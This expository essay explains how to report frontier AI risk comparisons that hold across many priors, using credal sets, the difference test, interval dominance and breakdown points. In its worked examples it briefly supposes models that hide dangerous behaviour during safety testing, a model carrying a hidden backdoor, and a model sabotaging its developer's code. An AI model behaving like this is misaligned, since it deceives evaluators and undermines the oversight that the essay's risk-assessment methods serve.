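# Reporting AI risk when only comparisons are robust to the choice of prior

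## Comparative risk conclusions and sets of priors

A comparative risk conclusion ranks two options by risk without specifying how large either risk is. Such conclusions matter in assessing frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems, because assessors often disagree enormously about the size of a risk but agree on which option is riskier. Suppose two assessors estimate the chance that a developer's new model will cause a catastrophe in the coming year, and do the same for its previous model. The first assessor estimates one in a million for the new model and one in two million for the previous one. The second estimates one in a thousand and one in two thousand. Their estimates for the new model differ by a factor of a thousand, but both assessors consider it riskier than the previous one.

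A joint report can say that the new model is riskier than the old one, since both assessors could endorse that statement. It cannot give either assessor's estimate as "the" risk. The average of the two estimates is about one in two thousand, which neither assessor believes and which depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. A range from one in a million to one in a thousand is honest, but the old model's range overlaps with it almost entirely, so a reader who saw only the two ranges could not tell that the assessors agree about anything. How useful the comparison between the models is depends on the decision at hand and on whether a third assessor with different assumptions would also accept it.

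### Risk assessments and safety cases

In established safety practice, risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the usual process, in which assessors set the scope and criteria, identify what could go wrong, estimate severity and likelihood, and compare the result with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and the assessors repeat the process. For frontier AI, most of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, and red-teaming, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour.

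Developers mostly write these assessments themselves. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The report then goes to the board and a separate oversight trust, and the public gets a redacted version. Outside review is required only in some cases. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the added transparency but notes that the reports still rest largely on self-reporting.

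Governments rely on such documents too. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and sets up a channel for reporting those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. Developers must also publish a summary of the results before releasing a frontier model, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These rules don't specify a method for assessing risk. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's Code of Practice requires "state of the art" risk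 modelling without defining it, and they find no consensus among specialists on what it would be.

A safety case is more demanding. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for use in a stated setting. The developer writes it, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator uses it to decide whether to approve that use. It has four parts: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The system is presumed unsafe at the start.

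A ranking alone does not establish whether a model meets the objectives. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a yearly probability of one in ten million or more as unacceptable for an event that kills at least a thousand people. If the two assessors above had events of that size in mind, both would reject the new model. With a ceiling of one in a hundred thousand, one assessor would accept it and the other would reject it, even though both agree that it is riskier than its predecessor.

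### Priors, evidence and credal sets

A prior is the probability distribution an assessor holds before seeing a given piece of evidence, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Take the hypothesis that a new model can give a novice decisive help with a biological weapon. One assessor starts at 1%. A trial then finds that novices who use the model do much better on relevant laboratory tasks than novices without it. Suppose this result is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. That factor of ten is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule applies it to the odds:

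posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds of 1 to 99 become 10 to 99, a posterior of about 9%. For a colleague who started at 10%, odds of 1 to 9 become 10 to 9, a posterior of about 53%.

The two assessors' odds are still elevenfold apart after the trial, because evidence that they interpret the same way multiplies both their odds by the same factor. Only very strong evidence brings the probabilities themselves together, by pushing both close to certainty. With a likelihood ratio of 10,000, both assessors would end at 99% or above. Estimates of catastrophe risk are far below that level. Tenfold evidence raises one in a million to about one in a hundred thousand, and one in a thousand to about one in a hundred, which leaves them a thousandfold apart. This largely explains why people who agree about every test result can still disagree about the level of risk.

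A single assessor may be unable to choose among priors from 1% to 10%. Each of these priors is admissible, meaning that the assessor cannot reasonably rule it out. All the probability distributions the assessor treats as admissible make up the credal set. To update it, the assessor applies Bayes' rule to every member. The range of 1% to 10% then becomes 9% to 53%, so the evidence widens the range in percentage points.

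The lower expectation of a quantity is its smallest expected value over the credal set, and the upper expectation is its largest. If the model would cause an average of 100 deaths a year when the hypothesis is true and none when it is false, the lower and upper expectations are 1 and 10 deaths a year before the trial and about 9 and 53 after it. A probability is the expectation of a quantity that equals one if the event happens and zero if it does not. A ranking of one option as riskier than another is robust if it holds under every distribution in the set. An assessor checks this by taking the difference between the two risks under each distribution, because the ranges of the two risks can overlap, as they did for the old and new models above.

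### Where the ideas come from

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared in size, and that for other pairs a person can tell which is greater without being able to measure the difference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on theories of imprecise belief. The statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a procedure in which a person starts with judgements such as "X is more likely than Y" and uses the probability axioms to derive further inequalities. On Good's account, most subjective probabilities can be placed only within an interval of values.

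The statistician James Berger described a robust Bayesian approach to data analysis in his 1984 essay *The robust Bayesian viewpoint*. The analyst chooses a class of plausible priors, and often a class of plausible likelihoods, and runs the ordinary Bayesian calculation on every combination. The answer is robust if it is about the same each time.

The philosopher Isaac Levi did the most to develop credal sets, beginning in the 1970s. He required the set to be convex, meaning that if it contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them, because an average is a possible way of resolving the conflict between them. Averaging preserves rankings: if two distributions both make the new model riskier, so does any average of them. But averaging can lose other judgments that the distributions share, such as independence. Suppose two experts both think that a pair of safeguards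 fail independently. One puts each failure at 10%, so that both fail 1% of the time, and the other puts each at 50%, so that both fail 25% of the time. Under the equally weighted average, each safeguard fails 30% of the time and both fail 13% of the time, rather than the 9% that independence would give.

Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) combined these ideas into a general theory. Its basic concept, the lower prevision, is the highest price at which a person is sure to buy a gamble, and the upper prevision is the lowest price at which they are sure to sell it. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if a hypothesis is true. If a person's credal set for that hypothesis runs from 1% to 10%, they would buy the ticket for up to $1, sell it for $10 or more, and decline to trade at prices in between. These two prices are the same as the lower and upper expectations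 of the ticket's payoff.

Good and Levi are usually read as disagreeing about why the interval exists. On the common reading of Good, a person has a precise probability within the interval but only imperfect access to it. Levi held that declining to name a number can reflect "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence does not warrant one. Levi's account seems to fit catastrophic AI risk better, because the problem there is missing evidence, which more introspection would do little to fix.

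### Why priors about catastrophic AI risk stay imprecise

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) compare the problem with drug regulation. A regulator who worries that a new drug harms the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how to detect it, and mainly needs its probability at a given dose. For frontier AI, nobody has yet thought of some of the relevant events. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters then price them. US terrorism insurance offers a precedent for putting numbers on events that have never happened. In a 2024 exercise, insurers were asked to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It is unclear whether different underwriters would arrive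 at similar numbers for AI, and the method leaves out any scenario that nobody writes.

Nuclear engineers faced a similar shortage of disasters. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 therefore broke a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability, and combined them. As Jackson and colleagues observe, that works when engineers can specify the ways of failing in advance, which nobody can yet do for general-purpose systems in open-ended use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that it is difficult to model how the steps of a scenario depend on one another. Two assessors who agree on the probability of every step could still differ ten-thousandfold on the probability of the whole scenario. Suppose an attack needs five steps and an attacker has a 10% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds once in a hundred thousand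 tries, but if any attacker who manages one step manages them all, it succeeds once in ten.

The systems also change faster than evidence about them accumulates. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators may test a model with less computing power, fewer attempts and poorer tools than later users will have, and that many harms emerge only once other companies have built the model into their products. The standards for assessing the systems change as well. After fully rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic revised it four times by July, and one of those revisions changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

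Capability evaluations show what a model can do, but Ziosi and colleagues stress that risk also depends on who would misuse the model and what would stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a failure to find risks does not show that they are low, since flaws often escape red teams with limited access or resources. Suppose a dangerous model would come through a round of red-teaming unflagged 60% of the time and a harmless one 95% of the time. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.63 for danger, and it lowers a 10% prior probability of danger only to about 6.6%.

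Anthropic (2026) judged in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A wide credal set is a reasonable response to such evidence and does not mean that the assessors did poor work. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly describes "strength of knowledge" as a rating that helps decision-makers put a risk estimate in context and is separate from the quality of the assessment.

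### Comparing models, hazards and safeguards

How much this imprecision affects a ranking depends on what the two options have in common. Two models from one developer face largely the same attackers and the same public defences, so an assessor who is pessimistic about attackers will rate both as riskier. Anthropic's policy already relies on comparisons like this. The company must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, and it has reported conclusions in the form "very low, but higher than for previous models". But a more capable model can be less risky if it ships with much stronger safeguards.

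The baseline may also be other companies' models. A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what other available systems already pose. Small increases can add up to a large total over time, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes of models that anyone can download.

A comparison between hazards, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and AI-assisted bioweapons, can draw on far fewer common factors because the attackers, defences and evidence all differ. An assessor can be pessimistic about one hazard and relaxed about the other without inconsistency, so admissible priors can easily reverse their ranking. Frontier AI risks also lack a common unit, since they include financial loss, physical injury, loss of trust and violations of rights. Ziosi and colleagues caution that numerical scores can give a false sense of precision when assessors use them across such different domains. A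 developer with a limited safety budget still has to make this comparison.

The simplest comparison of safeguards is between the same model with and without a given protection, because nearly everything cancels except the protection's effect. That effect is uncertain, since many safeguards for frontier AI lack a long track record, but an assessor who is sure that a safeguard does some good and no harm can rank the two cases without knowing how much good it does. Choosing between two different safeguards is harder. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does nothing to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code, and monitoring for sabotage does little about pathogens, so a developer who can implement only one of them has to compare the hazards.

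## How a ranking can hold when the estimates do not

An assessor can know which of two risks is larger while knowing little about the size of either, as long as most of the uncertainty affects both in the same way. Troffaes (2007) gives an example in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, using a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 28% to 70%. One bet pays 4 units on heads and nothing on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads but loses 0.3 on tails. Depending on the coin, the first bet is worth between 1.12 and 2.80 on average and the second between 0.93 and 2.78. The ranges are almost identical, but the first bet is better at every probability from 28% to 70%. Switching to the second gains 0.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, which raises the average payoff only if the probability of heads is above 75%.

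### The difference test and interval dominance

Call the credal set K, and let A and B be the harm from two options over a year. Each distribution p in K gives an expected harm for both options, written E_p[A] and E_p[B]. The difference test ranks B as riskier than A if

min over p in K of (E_p[B] − E_p[A]) > 0

The left-hand side is the lower expectation of the difference, with both options evaluated under each distribution. In Walley's buying-price interpretation, an assessor whose credal set passes the test would pay some amount to face A's risk instead of B's.

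Interval dominance is stricter. It ranks B as riskier only if

min over p in K of E_p[B] > max over q in K of E_q[A]

Here p and q can be different distributions, so the condition compares B's lowest expected harm with A's highest, even if no single assessor could hold both views. Troffaes proves that any pair that meets this condition also passes the difference test, because if B's lowest expected harm is above A's highest, B's is higher than A's under every distribution. The converse is false, since the two bets pass the difference test without meeting the condition. When the intervals overlap, interval dominance fails, but the ranking may still hold.

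The two tests can give very different results. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018), a review of decision rules, gives an example with four investments. Interval dominance ranks none of the six pairs, while the difference test ranks two. One investment has an expected utility between 30.2 and 54.8 and another between 2.8 and 49.7, but the first is better by at least 5.1 under every admissible distribution. The review concludes that interval dominance rules out too few options because it allows a different distribution for each option in a pair.

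A reader who has only the two published intervals cannot tell whether a ranking is robust unless the intervals are completely separate. If they overlap, someone has to calculate the difference between the two options under the admissible distributions, even when one interval is higher at both ends. In the same example, the investment with a range of 30.2 to 54.8 is higher at both ends than a third one, with a range of 29.0 to 35.6, but some admissible distributions favour the third investment by as much as 1.2.

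Troffaes notes that interval dominance needs 2n lower and upper expectations for n options, while the difference test needs n² − n. With ten models, that is 20 calculations instead of 90. An assessor with many options can save computation by running interval dominance first and using the difference test only on the pairs it leaves unranked.

Interval dominance also limits which rankings an assessor can reach, because it always produces an interval order. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) constructs such an order by giving each item a lower and an upper value and ranking one item strictly above another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. Suppose two developers have each released a new model that is riskier than their old one, and nobody can compare models across the two companies. This position is coherent, and an assessor can reach it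 with the difference test but not with interval dominance. If each new model's interval lies above its predecessor's, then whichever new model has the higher lower end must also lie above the other company's old model. The assessor would have to accept a comparison between companies or give up one of the comparisons within them.

### A worked example with a shared unknown

In quantitative models of AI risk, uncertainty can often cancel when two risks are compared. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. It estimates these factors first for attackers with little or no AI and then for attackers who use it. If a factor has the same value for two AI models, it multiplies both risks equally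 and doesn't affect which is larger.

Let t be the probability that someone makes a serious attempt at a catastrophic attack in the coming year. Suppose that assessors cannot narrow t down further than 0.00001 to 0.01. If attackers have access to model A, the attempt succeeds with probability 0.1. If they have model B, it succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.15 and 0.3. Multiplying gives:

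risk of A = 0.1 × t, which lies between 0.000001 and 0.001

risk of B = (0.15 to 0.3) × t, which lies between 0.0000015 and 0.003

All but the bottom 0.05% of A's interval lies inside B's.

For any given t, however, B's risk exceeds A's by at least 0.05 × t. The lower expectation of the difference is therefore 0.05 × 0.00001, or 0.0000005, which is above zero, so B is riskier. The upper expectation is 0.002, so the size of the difference is uncertain by a factor of 4,000, even though the assessors know its sign. They also know that B's risk is between 1.5 and 3 times A's, since t drops out of the ratio.

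Interval dominance fails here because it compares A's risk when t is 0.01 with B's risk when t is 0.00001. It would hold only if the highest admissible t were less than 1.5 times the lowest, but the highest is a thousand times the lowest. Research on attackers is unlikely to narrow the range that much, and ranking these two models doesn't require it.

The floor on t matters a little. If t could be arbitrarily close to zero, B would still be riskier at every positive value, but the lower expectation of the difference would be zero and the strict test would fail. If t could be exactly zero, the two models would tie there, and the assessors could say only that B is at least as risky as A.

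Evaluators of language models use a similar cancellation to deal with sampling error. When two models answer the same questions, a hard question tends to lower both scores, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that these shared effects cancel in the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference question by question. In Miller's invented example, one model scores 65.5% on a mathematics test and another scores 63.0%, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the paired difference runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Ignoring the pairing can reduce precision considerably. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that the unpaired intervals given for Meta's Llama 3 models were around 7 points, so two models would need scores about 10 points apart to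 count as different, and many were closer than that. The analogy is limited because evaluators can also reduce sampling error by asking more questions, but no number of questions put to the models would reveal t.

### When the unknown is not really shared

The ranking of A and B depends on t having the same value for both. If an assessor treats the two values as unrelated, t might be 0.01 for A and 0.00001 for B, or the other way round. The difference in risk then runs from about −0.001 to 0.003, so A and B can no longer be ranked, even though neither model's own interval has changed. The difference test now gives the same result as interval dominance, because any estimate for A can be paired with any estimate for B. The difference test can rank options that interval dominance cannot only because the options are linked.

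The link does not have to be exact equality. Write t_A and t_B for the two values and m for B's success probability. The risks are equal when

t_A / t_B = m / 0.1

This is the break-even ratio, and since m is between 0.15 and 0.3, the ratio is between 1.5 and 3. B is riskier if an attempt is less than 1.5 times as likely with A as with B, and A is riskier if it is more than three times as likely. Suppose that anyone can download A, while B runs only on its developer's servers, where the developer can ban suspicious users. If this makes an attempt twice as likely with A, then B is riskier only if its success probability is above 0.2, which the assessors do not know. But they no longer need to argue about whether t is 0.00001 or 0.01, and can discuss how much more attractive A is to attackers.

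Whether two AI models share a factor is an empirical question, and for cyberattacks the answer looks discouraging. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the four-factor method to nine attack scenarios, using estimates from human experts and from language models standing in for experts. No single factor drove the estimated increase in harm, because AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage. An assessor comparing two AI models therefore cannot simply assume that both face the same number of attackers. The human experts also disagreed much more about AI's effect on attackers, attempts and damage than about its effect on the probability of success, so the factors an assessor would most like to cancel are ones that AI changes.

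In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions but report this comparison as a tentative finding. It is not a robust ranking in the sense used here, because pooled estimates do not show whether each expert's own numbers would put the risk higher with AI.

Cancellation can also fail when a model's own factor depends on the shared one. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one with few attackers, where t is 0.00001, and one with many, where t is 0.01. A's success probability is 0.1 in both. B's is 0.3 in the first world and 0.05 in the second, perhaps because B's developer tightens its safeguards once attacks become common. B's average success probability is 0.175, higher than A's, but its risk is about half of A's because nearly all the risk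 comes from the world with many attackers. Comparing average success probabilities would therefore give the wrong ranking. This cannot happen in the main example, because B's factor is above A's at every value of t.

### Ranking models on the results of safety tests

Suppose that models A and B are each either dangerous or safe, and that neither showed any sign of danger in safety tests. A's tests were more thorough. Its clean result is 20 times as probable if A is safe as if it is dangerous, so the likelihood ratio for "dangerous" is 1/20. For B the ratio is 1/5. Assessors' prior probabilities that a model of this kind is dangerous range from 0.1% to 30%, but each assessor uses the same prior for both models.

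| Prior probability for both models | Probability that A is dangerous, after tests | Probability that B is dangerous, after tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.005% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.55% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 7.9% |

Again the ranges overlap, but B is higher in every row. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by 1/20 for A and by 1/5 for B, so B's posterior odds are four times A's whatever prior they share.

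With separate priors, the general relation is:

(B's posterior odds) / (A's posterior odds) = 4 × (B's prior odds) / (A's prior odds)

The order reverses once A's prior odds exceed four times B's. An assessor might think A is more likely to be dangerous because it is far more capable, and set the priors at 30% for A and 5% for B. After the tests, the probabilities are 2.1% for A and 1.0% for B, so A is still the more worrying model even though it did better on harder tests.

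So ranking the models from the test results requires a judgement that A's prior odds were less than four times B's. This comparison is much easier to defend than any particular prior. An assessor who starts at 0.1% for both models and a colleague who starts at 30% for both can agree on it without changing their priors.

The margin shrinks if the likelihood ratios are also uncertain. If A's could be from 1/30 to 1/10 and B's from 1/8 to 1/3, the least favourable combination is 1/10 for A and 1/8 for B, which lowers the break-even ratio from 4 to 1.25. Almost any reason to be more suspicious of A beforehand would then undo the ranking. Severity matters too, because B's expected harm is higher at every shared prior in the range above only if a dangerous A would do less than about 3.8 times as much damage as a dangerous B.

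### When likelihoods settle the matter for every prior

Mayo-Wilson and Saraf (2020), in *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism*, prove a general result about when all Bayesians must agree on a comparison of this kind. On their account, evidence is whatever makes everyone with a permissible prior more confident in a hypothesis. They take two observations, E and F, that bear on the same two hypotheses, H1 and H2, and ask when E supports H1 over H2 at least as strongly as F does, for every possible prior. Leaving aside a technical condition about outcomes with zero probability, this happens exactly when

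P(E | h1) × P(F | h2) ≥ P(E | h2) × P(F | h1)

for every specific hypothesis h1 that falls under H1 and every h2 that falls under H2. Rearranged, the inequality says that the likelihood ratio of E is at least as large as that of F. If H1 is "dangerous", H2 is "safe", E is B's test result and F is A's, the inequality reduces to 1/5 ≥ 1/20. That is why B came out higher in every row of the table.

The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the likelihoods and that the prior does not depend on which experiment someone runs. The second assumption is natural for two tests of one thing, since choosing a test does not change what it measures. A and B are different models, though, so an assessor who applies the theorem to them must also assume that both had the same prior, which cannot be derived from the mathematics.

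The theorem also covers only a finite number of specific hypotheses, and every pair of them has to satisfy the inequality. That is hard to achieve because "dangerous" can cover several different conditions. Suppose that some dangerous models misbehave openly and others hide it during testing. A's tests catch open misbehaviour well, with a likelihood ratio of 1/20, but cannot detect concealment, so the ratio for hidden danger is 1. B's tests have a ratio of 1/5 for both kinds. An assessor who expects only open misbehaviour will rank B as more likely to be dangerous, as before. One who puts more than about 16% of the prior probability of danger on concealment will rank A higher. The two assessors can disagree on the ranking even if each uses the same prior for both models and they agree on the overall prior probability of danger.

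Mayo-Wilson and Saraf give a starker example, in which eight heads in ten tosses can raise the probability that a coin favours tails. Someone nearly certain that the coin lands heads almost every time would find two tails in ten tosses surprising, and would double their minuscule probability that it favours tails. If every prior is permissible, even evidence that looks clear may not favour a broad hypothesis under all of them. Ruling out extreme priors restores agreement, and in the coin example a modest restriction is enough.

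Assessors would also find it hard to agree on numerical likelihoods. To measure how often dangerous frontier models pass a given test, they would need many frontier models known to be dangerous. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf compare such situations to Galileo's in 1610, when he saw four objects moving with Jupiter. He could not measure how often he would have seen this if the objects did not orbit the planet, but astronomers could reasonably agree that the observation was more probable if the objects did. Mayo-Wilson and Saraf show that people who agree only on the order of the likelihoods can still agree that an observation favours one specific hypothesis over another, but in general they cannot agree on which of two observations favours it more. Assessors in that position could all find both models' test results reassuring and still not agree on which model's results were stronger evidence of safety.

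### Why some pairs stay unranked

Under a single probability distribution, the expected difference between two risks is one number. Its sign ranks the pair, and zero means a tie. A credal set gives a range of numbers. If the range includes both positive and negative values, some distributions in the set rank the pair one way and some the other, so the pair stays unranked. Requiring unanimity therefore yields only a partial ranking. The coin example at the start of this section comes from a set of six bets, which form 15 pairs. The difference test ranks two of the pairs, and interval dominance ranks one of those two. The ranking of the other 13 depends on the coin.

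An unranked pair is not a tie. If two models were equally risky, any small increase in one model's risk would make it the riskier one. But when assessors treat t as unrelated for A and B, adding 0.0001 to A's risk leaves the pair unranked, because the difference still ranges from negative to positive. Unlike equality, being unranked is also not transitive. A developer's new model can be riskier than its old one while neither is comparable with a rival company's model. If "unranked" meant "equal", both would equal the rival's model and therefore each other. Rankings that hold are transitive, because if every distribution puts C above B and B above A, every distribution puts C above A.

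*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) proves that a preference which holds over a whole credal set also holds over every subset of it, so removing distributions can add rankings but cannot remove them. A slight narrowing is enough to rank two of the six bets. One pays 3 units on heads and 2 on tails, and the other pays 0.5 on heads and 3 on tails. If the probability of heads ranges from 28% to 70%, the pair is unranked because the second bet is better by 0.02 units at 28%. Raising the lower limit to 29% makes the first bet better throughout the range. How an assessor can justify such a limit depends on how they construct the credal set.

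Two assessors with different credal sets therefore cannot reach opposite robust rankings if their sets share even one distribution, since that distribution would have to rank the pair both ways. One of them may still be able to rank a pair that the other cannot. Narrowing a credal set only deletes distributions, whereas updating on new evidence by Bayes' rule replaces every distribution in the set, so evidence can destroy a ranking as well as create one, as the safety tests did for two models that had started out equal.

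## Choosing the priors and finding where a ranking breaks

A robust ranking is only as credible as the set of priors behind it, called the credal set, because an assessor can make almost any two options rank by leaving out enough priors. Statisticians commonly build a credal set from expert opinion, from bounds on a model's inputs, or by widening a single prior through contamination or a limit on odds. Whatever the method, reporting how far the set can grow before the ranking fails is usually more informative than defending one size.

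### Four ways to build a credal set

**Expert opinion.** If n experts hold the distributions p₁ to pₙ, the credal set contains all their weighted averages:

K = {w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ : no weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1}

Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, gives disagreement among experts as one reason to use sets of distributions. A set built from a panel's priors includes every weighted average of them, but nothing more extreme than the members' own views. The difference test is easy to run on this set because the expected difference under a weighted average of the priors is the same weighted average of the experts' expected differences. The lowest value therefore occurs at one expert's prior, and the assessor only has to check the experts one by one. A panel of like-minded people gives a narrow set, and a single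 eccentric member can block a ranking that everyone else accepts.

**Bounds on parameters.** Here the assessor gives each uncertain input θᵢ of a risk model a lower and an upper limit:

K = {p_θ : lᵢ ≤ θᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every input i}

In models that multiply factors together, the difference between two risks changes linearly with each input when the others are fixed. Its lowest value is therefore at a corner, where every input is at its upper or lower limit. Ten inputs have 1,024 corners, which a computer can check quickly, although Cozman warns that the number of combinations grows too fast for large models. Some corners are combinations that nobody believes, such as every input at its most alarming value. The set of priors also assumes that the model's structure is correct, so no choice of inputs can add a route to harm that the model omits.

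**Contamination.** The assessor starts with a base prior π₀ and supposes that a share ε of it should be replaced by something else:

K = {(1 − ε)π₀ + εq : q belongs to Q}

Q is the set of permitted replacements. If it contains every distribution, q can put all its weight on the worst outcome. *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) describes Q as a choice that should keep the whole class plausible. An unrestricted Q treats pessimistic and sceptical views very differently. Suppose π₀ gives an attack a probability of 0.1% and ε is 4%. The class then covers probabilities from 0.096% to about 4.1%, which includes the view that an attack is forty times as likely as under π₀, but not the view that it is half as likely. This omission is serious for catastrophic AI risk, where many of the people who disagree are sceptics.

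**Density ratios.** This class limits how far the odds between any two outcomes x and y can move from the base prior's odds:

1/k ≤ [p(x)/p(y)] ÷ [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] ≤ k

With k = 10, an attack with a base probability of 0.1% can have any probability from about 0.01% to 1%, so the class can include both sceptical and pessimistic priors. New evidence leaves k unchanged if everyone agrees on the likelihoods. The weakness of the class is that every prior in it gives zero probability to any outcome that has zero probability under π₀. Unlike an unrestricted contamination class, it therefore cannot express doubt about a hazard that the base prior ignores.

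### The breakdown point

With a contamination class, an assessor can calculate exactly how much doubt a ranking survives. Let Δ be the harm from option B minus the harm from option A. Suppose that the base prior gives an expected difference of D, which is above zero, and that in the worst case for the ranking Δ is −m. Under any prior in the class,

expected difference = (1 − ε)D + ε × (expected difference under q)

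This is lowest when q is certain of the worst case, which gives

lowest expected difference = (1 − ε)D − εm

The ranking fails once this reaches zero. Setting it to zero gives D = ε(D + m), so the breakdown point is

ε = D / (D + m)

If D = 0.02 and m = 0.5, the breakdown point is 0.02/0.52, or about 3.8%.

These numbers could arise when an assessor compares two models, A and B, by the yearly probability of a serious security breach. If A is as sound as it looks, B's probability is 3 percentage points higher than A's. If A contains a hidden backdoor, A's probability is 50 percentage points higher than B's. The base prior gives the backdoor a probability of 1 in 53, or 1.9%, which makes the expected difference 0.02. At the breakdown point, the probability of a backdoor is 3 in 53, or 5.7%. Anyone who thinks a backdoor is less likely than that should accept that B is riskier.

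The breakdown point depends heavily on m. If the assessor restricts Q so that no replacement gives an average difference below −0.1, the breakdown point rises to about 17%. But suppose the assessor counts deaths, B causes 10 more deaths a year than A under the base prior, and in the worst case A kills a million more people than B. The breakdown point is then 0.001%. Almost no ranking of catastrophic harms survives unrestricted contamination, so an assessor has to say which part of the prior is in doubt.

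In the attack example from the previous section, the ranking never breaks if only t, the probability of an attempt, is in doubt. If the success probabilities (0.1 with model A and at least 0.15 with model B) are also in doubt, the worst surprise is that attackers always succeed with A and never with B. With B's probability at 0.15, D is 0.05t and m is t, so t cancels and the breakdown point is 4.8% however likely an attempt is. If the surprise can also raise t from 0.00001 to 0.01, the breakdown point drops to about 0.005%.

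### Testing the sign after new data

Bayes' rule involves a division that could make the difference test harder to run after new data, but the division turns out not to matter for the sign. Let θ stand for a possible state of the world, such as "A has a backdoor", and let L(θ) be the probability of the data in that state. Then

expected difference after the data = Σ π(θ)L(θ)Δ(θ) ÷ Σ π(θ)L(θ)

The denominator, or normalising constant, is the probability that the prior π gave to the data. It is positive for every prior under which the data were possible, so the expression has the same sign as the numerator. The numerator is linear in π, meaning that its value under an average of two priors is the average of its values under each. The assessor can therefore check the same extreme priors as before and skip the division. Cozman describes a more general version, due to the statistician Michael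 Lavine, which finds the lowest posterior probability by repeatedly checking whether that probability exceeds some value k, with only a subtraction needed for each check.

The formula for the breakdown point also keeps the same form, N/(N + M), where N is the numerator under the base prior and −M is the lowest value of L(θ)Δ(θ) in any state. Suppose an auditor searches A for a backdoor and finds nothing. If a sound model has a 95% chance of a clean result and a model with a backdoor has a 60% chance, the breakdown point rises from 3.8% to 6.9%. If the audit misses only 10% of backdoors, the breakdown point rises to 35%.

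Data that conflict with the base prior can have the opposite effect. In *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, Al-Labadi and Evans (2015) show that the Bayesian inferences they study are robust when the data fit the prior, but that robustness can fail when the two conflict. The paper includes Peter Huber's formulas for the range of posterior probabilities under contamination. Suppose a hypothesis has a base probability of 0.1% and ε is 2%, so that its probability before the data lies between about 0.1% and 2.1%. Suppose the observed result is then 50 times as probable under the hypothesis as it was under the base prior overall. The base prior now gives the hypothesis a probability of 5%, but the 2% allowance for error widens the range across the class to between 4.9% and 53%.

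Some disagreements persist no matter how much data we collect. Abraham and Cadre (2004), in *Asymptotic Global Robustness in Bayesian Decision Theory*, consider how high to build a dam when the engineers are unsure how to weigh the cost of building against the cost of floods. After 100 simulated observations of peak water levels, the best height was somewhere between 2.7 and 7.7 metres. More observations would barely narrow that range, because the remaining disagreement was about costs. Further testing will likewise do little to settle a ranking of AI hazards that depends on how many stolen bank accounts are as bad as one death.

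### Dilation

Sometimes an observation widens an interval whatever the result, which statisticians call dilation. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, give a standard example in which two tosses of a fair coin may be related in some unknown way. The tosses might always match, always differ, or do anything in between. Before the first toss, the probability of heads on the second is exactly 50%. After it, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100%, whether the first toss came up heads or tails. The widening from 1–10% to 9–53% in the laboratory trial described earlier was not dilation, because a negative result would have narrowed the range.

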